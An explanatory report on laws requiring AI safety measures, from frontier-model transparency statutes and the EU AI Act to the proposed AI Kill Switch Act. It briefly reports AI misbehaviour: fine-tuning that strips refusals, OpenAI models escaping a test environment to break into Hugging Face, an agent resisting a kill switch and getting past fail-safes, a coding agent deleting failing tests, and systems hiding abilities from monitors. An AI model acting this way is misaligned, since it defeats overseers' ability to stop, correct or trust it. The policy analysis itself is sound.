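# Requiring safety measures in deployed AI systems: commands, compensation and holdouts

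## What a safety mandate is and whom it binds

A safety mandate is a legal duty to carry out a safety measure, backed by a penalty. Lawmakers have imposed such duties on car makers, meat packers and chemical plants for decades, and in the 2020s they began to impose them on companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI mandate may require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to block certain requests, to keep a way to shut a system down, or to report accidents to an agency.

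Much of this lawmaking concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for singling them out because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, a widely used model is hard to protect from misuse, and its abilities can spread quickly beyond the company that built it. One of the main dangers the paper lists is a model that lets a non-expert design and make a chemical or biological weapon. Rules against this are hard to write because much of the same knowledge is useful to chemistry students.

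### One system, from training to user

Suppose a small education company sells schools a chatbot that tutors students in chemistry. The chatbot runs on a language model trained by a separate developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model or has one trained. The developer chose the training data and produced the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. It also trained the model to refuse some requests, including requests for help with chemical weapons.

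The education company is the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs an AI system for users or for its own work. It writes the tutor's standing instructions and decides who may log in. It can also add filters, which are programs that read each question or answer and block some of them. Both companies rely on a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Nearly all AI deployments depend on such firms for computing and storage, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

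Who controls the servers and the logs depends on how the developer released the model. If the developer kept the weights to itself, the tutor sends each pupil's question to servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. The developer can then filter and record every exchange and cut the operator off. The operator knows things the developer may not, such as which pupil asked and what the lesson was about. If the developer published the weights, the operator can run its own copy on machines it owns or rents. In that case the operator alone controls the filters and logs, and the developer cannot cut the operator off.

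A third company may come between them. Suppose the education company hires a specialist to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of data, here chemistry textbooks. According to Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training and can undo a model's refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. In one experiment they cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface so that it would act on harmful instructions. Another experiment showed that ordinary, harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so the specialist might unknowingly hand back a tutor that answers questions the original refused. Williams and colleagues found few confirmed cases of real harm from modified models, which they attribute partly to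 the difficulty of proving the cause. Many organisations are nevertheless in a position to modify models. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

Knowledge, like control, is divided among companies. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' limits and failures but not how customers will use them, while the businesses that use a model know their own purposes but may never hear of failures found further up the supply chain. They conclude that a rule placing the whole burden on one company would make it answer for things it can neither see nor control. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) offers a more practical approach, which would assign each task to whoever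 has substantially better access or ability to do it. The developer would then test the bare model for weapons knowledge, and the education company would do most of the monitoring of what pupils ask.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, and the two meanings are often confused. The Act also separates providers of general-purpose models from providers of the systems built on them, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, so the education company could be both a system provider and a deployer. A deployer that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, legally becomes a provider, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025).

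Lawmakers must also decide which developers a frontier rule covers. The usual trigger is the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that such thresholds will remain useful. They point to o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, because models of its type gain much of their ability from computation used while answering. They would rather cover companies based on how much they spend each year on AI research or computing. That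 trigger should stay useful for longer, although it would miss a small firm that turns someone else's open model into something dangerous.

### Four kinds of duty

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by whether they apply when a company plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. Each stage has its own kind of duty, and a duty to disclose is a fourth kind.

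A specific-measure rule names the required measure. For the chemistry tutor, it might require every question and answer to pass through a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give a milder example, in which a chatbot must respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such rules by confirming that the filter is on, sending it forbidden questions and reading the logs. Outsiders can follow the process too because, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes, specific rules are usually public, clear-cut and short enough to read.

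Users later find wordings that the filter misses, or the next model accepts photographs while the filter reads only text, yet the company still complies with the letter of the rule. Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm obliged to use one technology loses its incentive to look for a better one. They think such rules work where firms are similar and their technology is stable, but the AI industry fits that description poorly.

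A performance rule sets the required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, the tutor must not give an untrained user meaningful help towards a chemical weapon. Enforcing such a rule depends on measuring the result. Suppose the law allows one dangerous answer in 10,000 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the tutor meets that standard, an inspector would need about 30,000 attempts without a single failure, and a chemist to judge the doubtful answers. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of question the inspector tested, and someone determined to cause harm will ask other kinds. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow products such as an AI-assisted car brake. For general-purpose models, they expect the outputs of concern to be too numerous, or too hard to define, for a regulator to monitor.

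If a regulator can neither name the right measure nor measure the result, it can impose a framework duty, which requires the company to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. Older forms of this kind of regulation did not always require publication. For the tutor, the plan would describe the system's uses and list the ways it could go wrong, including by helping someone with weapons. It would also specify who tests for each failure and what happens when a test goes badly. Inspectors first check the plan against general criteria and then compare it with what the company did. American meat inspectors already work this way. They may review a plant's food-safety plan and records and take their own samples, though the plant needs no approval before it starts.

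A company may write a weak plan or never carry its plan out, and Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when that happens. C is the cost of planning, and M is the company's own net gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. Without any law, a company plans if it expects M to exceed C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. If a law adds an expected penalty P for not carrying out a finished plan, the company will carry out a loss-making plan only if the loss is smaller than P. Suppose a weapons filter costs the education company $2 million a year and brings in no customers. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of imposing a $10 million fine, P is $1 million, so the company leaves the filter off.

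A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write plans but not to follow them. About 80% of the facilities in one survey still carried out at least some of their projects, probably because using fewer chemicals often saves money. An AI developer saves no money by making its system refuse to explain nerve agents, so a framework duty aimed at weapons needs penalties both for failing to write a plan and for failing to follow it. If planning is voluntary and only the failure to follow a plan is penalised, firms may avoid planning. Coglianese and Crum cite better results elsewhere, including a fall in foodborne illness after food-safety planning became compulsory. That is encouraging, but food companies have their own reasons to plan well, because unsafe food harms their customers.

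A disclosure duty requires a company to give information to the public or to an agency, such as how an AI tutor scored on weapons questions or that a pupil obtained a weapon recipe from it. An inspector checks that the report arrived on time and matches the company's internal records, but the duty doesn't require anyone to make the tutor safer. Sugarman's *Outcome-Based Regulatory Strategies for Promoting Greater Patient Safety* contrasts required disclosure, which relies on the market's response to hospitals' published error rates, with performance-based regulation, which makes a hospital cut its errors or pay heavily. Market pressure is weaker for the tutor because, while patients can choose another hospital, the victims of a chemical attack were probably never the tutor's customers. Disclosure is therefore useful here mainly for helping regulators decide what to require next.

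One statute can combine all four duties. Coglianese and Crum, who favour plans over fixed rules, would still allow a few specific measures where the danger and the remedy are both well understood.

### With or without something in return

A government can require the same filter on different terms. An unconditional mandate applies whether or not the company accepts anything in return. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, describes a 1989 federal car-safety standard that required manufacturers to fit either lap belts or lap-and-shoulder belts in rear inner seats. The government gave manufacturers nothing in return.

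A company takes on a conditional mandate to get a benefit, such as protection from certain lawsuits. The familiar form is a licence, which *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes as an authorisation that a firm must obtain before it may sell and must then keep, often by continuing to obey rules. If no one may sell a chatbot without a licence, companies that want to sell chatbots have little choice, and the paper notes that licensing can be classed as a form of ordinary command.

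Under a compensated mandate, the government pays some or all of the cost. Congress might order developers to run the nerve-agent filter and reimburse them for the computing. The government could also provide help in kind, such as the training and expertise that Coglianese and Lazer mention as a subsidy for safety planning.

### Who may give the order in the United States

Congress can legislate only under the powers listed in the Constitution, and the most important one here is the power over interstate commerce. Federal agencies can make binding rules only where a statute authorizes them to. States don't need a listed power to legislate, because they have a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The Supreme Court calls this the "police power", and the federal government lacks it.

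When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails. This displacement of state law is called preemption, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into express and implied types. Congress may displace state law explicitly. Courts may also infer displacement, either because federal regulation fills the whole field, as with nuclear safety, or because a state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

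As of December 2026 the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states have legislated first. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither a president nor the Commission has the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group's argument is strong against the order, which cannot repeal a state law by itself. The Commission's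 theory is harder to dismiss because it rests on a claimed conflict with an existing federal scheme, and courts have not yet ruled on it.

Congress could settle much of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state laws less strict than its own terms. Industry would prefer one standard for all fifty states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which the head of a technology trade group warned that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. A Utah legislator answered that states can test approaches for Congress to build on.

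Two amendments limit what government may do even where it has power to act. The Tenth reserves to the states or the people every power that the Constitution neither gives to the United States nor denies to the states (Liberty Fund, *US Bill of Rights (1st 10 Amendments)*). The Fifth ends "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation" (Center for Civic Education, *Bill of Rights*).

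The Supreme Court has read the Tenth Amendment and the structure of the Constitution to protect states from commandeering, which is a federal order that a state make, keep, repeal or enforce a law. Congress may therefore order the education company to run a filter, but it may not order the Utah legislature to pass a law requiring one. The Fifth Amendment protects the company by requiring the government to compensate owners if it takes their property or burdens it so heavily that the burden counts as a taking. A developer might argue that an order to hand over its weights, or to switch off a model that cost a billion dollars to train, is a taking.

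Any safety mandate for AI therefore raises three questions: whether this government may require this measure of this party, whether it must compensate the party if so, and what happens if some parties refuse. The last question is as much about economics as law. If nine developers screen for nerve agents and a tenth does not, a poisoner will use the tenth. That company may be a holdout, a party that withholds consent or compliance that others need in order to get better terms or keep an advantage. It may also be a free rider, which benefits from safety that others pay for. The remedies differ because a better offer may persuade a holdout that wants better terms, while a company content to be a free rider has no reason to negotiate.

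## What AI laws now require developers and operators to do

American states mostly require companies that train frontier models to adopt safety frameworks and disclose information. For chatbots that talk to children or to people in distress, they require specific measures. The European Union combines these kinds of duty and also bans a few uses of AI. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers, such as once in 10,000 attempts.

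### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to keep a way of shutting them down completely, along with other safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes his reasons in its analysis of a later bill. He wanted rules that were based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing and that could keep pace with the technology. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, even when they did harmless work, and ignored smaller models in risky settings.

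Newsom then set up a working group, which reported in June 2025. The legislature based SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on the group's recommendations. The law mainly requires large developers to publish what they do about the worst risks, and it has no shutdown requirement.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains whom the law covers and what it requires. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. The statute,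 reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, broadly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

The other main duties concern disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must include the results of their safety assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include unauthorised access to model weights, a loss of control that injures someone,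 and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Employees who report dangers can sue if the company retaliates, but only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of the law.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same design, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
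| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration and the ban on false statements; 1 January 2028 for most other duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
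| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties begin a year later. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file naming its owners and contacts. The National Law Review reports that failing to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day. The requirements for frameworks, audits and incident reports begin in January 2028, according to the table of dates in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

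These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer has its offices, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts whom Mondaq cites expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A section of SB 53 (reproduced in Counsel Stack, 2025) requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

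The penalties are small for companies of this size. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. If the state caught one breach in ten and always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty for skipping a safety test would be $100,000. Delaying a major release to run the test could easily cost more. The fine alone is therefore a weak reason to comply, although repeated violations would add up and a public case would hurt the company in other ways.

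### A duty to follow one's own plan

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that developers used to make voluntarily. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that never publishes a framework. The law is much looser about what the framework must contain. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of topics, such as setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and applying mitigations, but does not set a level of risk that the developer must stay below.

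Suppose Developer A's framework promises that, before every release, outside testers will try to get instructions for a nerve agent from the model, and that the company will not release the model if they succeed. Developer B's framework says the company considers chemical risks and tests for them where it judges testing useful. Both frameworks describe an approach, but if both companies then release a model without testing it, the Attorney General has a clear case against A and hardly any against B. The law therefore gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to prefer B's wording, although customers and critics may still reward a company that commits to more.

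A developer can also change its promises, but SB 53 requires it to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. To study how developers have revised their promises, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or what the company must do when a model crosses that threshold.

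About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, the developer's own account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention the subject even vaguely. Developers failed to make 70% of weakenings clear, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

A language model did the first round of coding for these figures, and Zhu, who had designed the coding rules, checked about a third of the results individually. No second person coded the documents independently. The collection also includes documents from before SB 53 took effect, so it shows how developers revise their plans and does not count violations of the law. Some weakened commitments may have been sensible corrections, for instance when a test turned out to measure nothing useful. Even so, the pattern is a problem for a law that depends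 on outsiders reading these documents.

Zhu proposes an easy remedy, requiring companies to list every change. A company can justify reorganising its plan at length without mentioning that it dropped a test. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its main safety policy that show every alteration. One revision contained five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, while the company's written summaries alone would have left two unclear.

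Even a clear promise does little if nobody checks whether the company keeps it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats outright lying as less of a concern, because a published framework leaves a written record that regulators can use later if a company's claims prove false. But that record will help most after something has gone wrong, which is too late to prevent a harm such as a chemical attack.

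Illinois tries to catch problems earlier. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it substantially complies with the act, including by following its own framework. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted report. The audit would expose Developer A if it skipped the tests it promised, but Developer B could pass because it promised very little in its framework.

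Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's concern that AI evaluators have a reason to please the companies they audit, because they sign contracts with them. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the most powerful developers and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

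In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and government checks their claims. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. But it leaves large choices to California, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It concludes that the state will need stronger evaluation of AI systems and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. These are weaknesses in the government's ability to check companies' claims, and they would remain even if most companies published frameworks.

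In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in that injures nobody does not clearly fit the current categories of critical safety incident in California's SB 53. OpenAI then asked the state to amend the law so that developers must monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would also move the law from company-written plans towards measures that the legislature chooses.

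### Named measures for chatbots and synthetic images

California already requires specific measures for companion chatbots, which are systems built to hold personal, human-like conversations over time. Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, an operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Coglianese and Crum offered almost exactly this rule as a mild example of a specific measure. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

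These duties apply to whoever makes the chatbot available to people in California, whether or not they trained the model. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a person injured by a violation can sue for damages and a court order to stop it. From July 2027, operators must also send yearly reports, without personal details, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data.

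An inspector can check compliance with SB 243's hotline requirement by sending the chatbot a message that expresses suicidal thoughts and seeing whether it gives the hotline number. A lawyer for an injured user can do the same, which makes private lawsuits more practical than under SB 53. But this test covers little of the conversation, because a chatbot could give the number once and then go on to deepen a teenager's despair.

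California addressed part of that problem with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide. OpenAI supported the law, which is the first in the US to require independent child safety audits and annual risk assessments for chatbots, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. The version of the bill that CalMatters summarises would require operators, from July 2027, to assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The assessment would have to cover the chatbot's design and configuration and summarise any tests for listed harms.

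SB 1119 therefore adds a planning duty to SB 243's fixed measures. Its audits also differ from those in Illinois. Under the definitions in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, the auditor must assess the controls the operator needs to comply with the statute's own child safety rules. A vague plan helps an operator less if the auditor checks it against duties that the legislature wrote.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers can choose their own technique, such as a hidden watermark or data attached to the file. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company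 with the same $500 million in revenue, 3% would be $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent, the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The EU decided that labelling such images was not enough. A watermark would do little for the person pictured, who is humiliated even if everyone knows the image is fake.

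### The EU timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, introduced the ban on nudification apps and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices.

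The education company's chemistry tutor could be a high-risk system if it grades pupils or decides what they study next. The company would then need a risk management process, technical records, automatic logs and a design that lets people oversee the system. A school using the tutor would be a deployer under the Act and would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tutor and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties combine required planning with a few specific measures. Because of the delay, both organisations have more than a year to prepare.

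The postponement does not affect general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

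A voluntary code of practice, which some developers have declined to sign, gives providers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office, as Zhu notes. This resembles California's SB 53, but the Act imposes a stronger duty because it requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk, while SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and follow it. A European regulator could tell Developer B that its plan is too weak to meet the Act.

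### Should a plan have to be good enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, wants Congress to give a federal regulator that power. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is a fair description of the three state laws but too sweeping for Europe. The group also says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years. Zhu's finding that most changes weakened or removed a commitment lends this some support.

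The group's detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover companies that have passed 10^26 operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a framework covering five dangers:

- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- AI systems acting outside human control

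The company would have to explain how it tests a model for each danger and why those tests are sufficient. It would also specify which results trigger a response and when it will notify the federal government. The regulator would set minimum standards for all of this.

Government examiners would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the minimum standards. Private verifiers might later help with the first check, but only the government would ever make the second. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would rely on licensed private organisations to assess whether a framework is adequate. Under the group's plan, Developer B would fail because its framework contains no test and no threshold. Developer A's framework has both, but an examiner could still reject its test if, for example, the testers had only an afternoon with the model.

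Opponents of fixed standards answer that such rules would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with the technology reflects the same worry. A required weapons test could become outdated as new models appear, just as the tutor's text-only filter would. Companies might also meet a required minimum and then spend nothing further on safety.

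Under a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle, and no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. Companies would report every quarter on how far AI is automating their own research, so that officials could see when progress was likely to outpace the next review. The regulator could require all developers to adopt a measure that one had shown to be workable, and could demand more than the industry had already achieved. Complying would not make companies immune from lawsuits, states could set stricter rules, and the plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

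Companies that meet the legal minimum have no immunity and could still lose in court, which is probably the best protection against the minimum becoming a ceiling. The rising standard is less clearly helpful. A developer that demonstrates a better safeguard may be legally required to keep using it forever, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about it. But its rivals would have to pay for the safeguard too, so it would lose less by going first. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how expensive the safeguard is and how easily rivals can copy it.

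How quickly the standards become outdated depends on how they are written. Lists of forbidden chemicals or required test questions would need constant revision. A rule that every plan must name a test, a threshold and a consequence would have made sense for the models of 2023 and still does. The ban on smaller safety margins is harder to apply, because officials would first have to measure the margin, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in more ways than anyone can test. The proposal would therefore need examiners who can judge technical evidence, and it includes dedicated funding and hiring powers to recruit them.

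Industry does not oppose changing standards in principle. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for institutions that can update standards as new evidence emerges. The harder dispute is over who decides that a plan is good enough, and how soon. Those who favour starting with transparency can reasonably argue that a regulator needs evidence from incident reports and published frameworks before it sets a minimum standard. California has collected that evidence only since January 2026. But Congress would need very little of it to require that plans contain a definite test and a stated consequence, and it could adopt that rule while the evidence for more detailed standards accumulates.

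## Orders to restrict or shut down a running system

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, a requirement that SB 53 left out. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident.

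Under the bill, officials would send an order and the company would carry it out. The government would have no shutdown button of its own, according to Anadolu Agency. The government's power would therefore depend on how well the company controls its own system.

### Which companies need the switch, and what it must do

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The developer of the model behind the chemistry tutor would probably qualify. The education company also operates a system built on that model, but its revenue is far too small.

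Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could soon change. By the same deadline, it would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop the system from producing answers
- cut off its users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
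- shut the system down

The department must also consider requiring milder tools, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill leaves the choice to the department, though some accounts, including Anadolu Agency's, describe these tools as mandatory. Suppose the tutor's model began explaining how to make nerve agents. A school would much rather lose answers about toxic chemistry than lose the whole tutor. Unless the department requires the milder tools, the developer could comply with the law and still be unable to block only those answers.

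This is a loose specific-measure rule because it names the abilities but leaves the engineering to the company. The department would publish voluntary technical standards within 180 days, which could be three months after the binding rules. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. This is a serious gap, because an inspector who only reads a company's description of its kill switch could pass one that doesn't work. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch in 2026 and got past several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually.

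The required abilities also depend on the company controlling every copy of the model, which it no longer does once other people have downloaded published weights. When the department updates the definitions, the bill requires it to consider how companies release their weights, but updated definitions cannot restore a company's control over copies already downloaded.

### What triggers an order, and how a company can fight it

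The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident would count if a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend would also count if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

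The last trigger is a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives grave examples, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. A coding agent that deletes failing tests so that its work appears to pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. For the coding agent, a proportionate response might be to suspend a few accounts or do nothing.

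Although the definition is broad, it may miss both of the events that the sponsors cite. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that this no longer counted as testing once the models broke into another company, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The Anthropic case is harder to fit because officials feared what people might do with the models, and the bill allows an order only after an incident.

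After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, so a shutdown would stop the model without destroying it. The company must also notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

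Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine and keep the system running. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which a company would find much harder to treat as a business expense.

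The bill has no clause on compensation or liability. The developer would pay to build and maintain the switch and would lose revenue during a shutdown. If the tutor were shut down in the week before exams, the bill would not protect the developer from a claim by the education company, or help the education company with a claim from its schools. The Fifth Amendment would determine whether the government owed the developer anything.

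### Objections to a kill switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises several objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, including doubt that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. His doubt seems justified for the orders, because the Secretary must first establish that an incident occurred and consult two other officials, while software can finish a break-in within hours. It is less persuasive as an objection to the duty to keep a working switch, because a company could use the switch without waiting for the government.

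Thierer also worries that companies will treat a legal minimum as a ceiling, which he calls a "false baseline of safety". This is less of a concern for a shutdown than for a weapons test, because a shutdown is judged mainly by whether the system stops. A weak federal standard could still do harm if companies relied on a switch that worked only under easy conditions.

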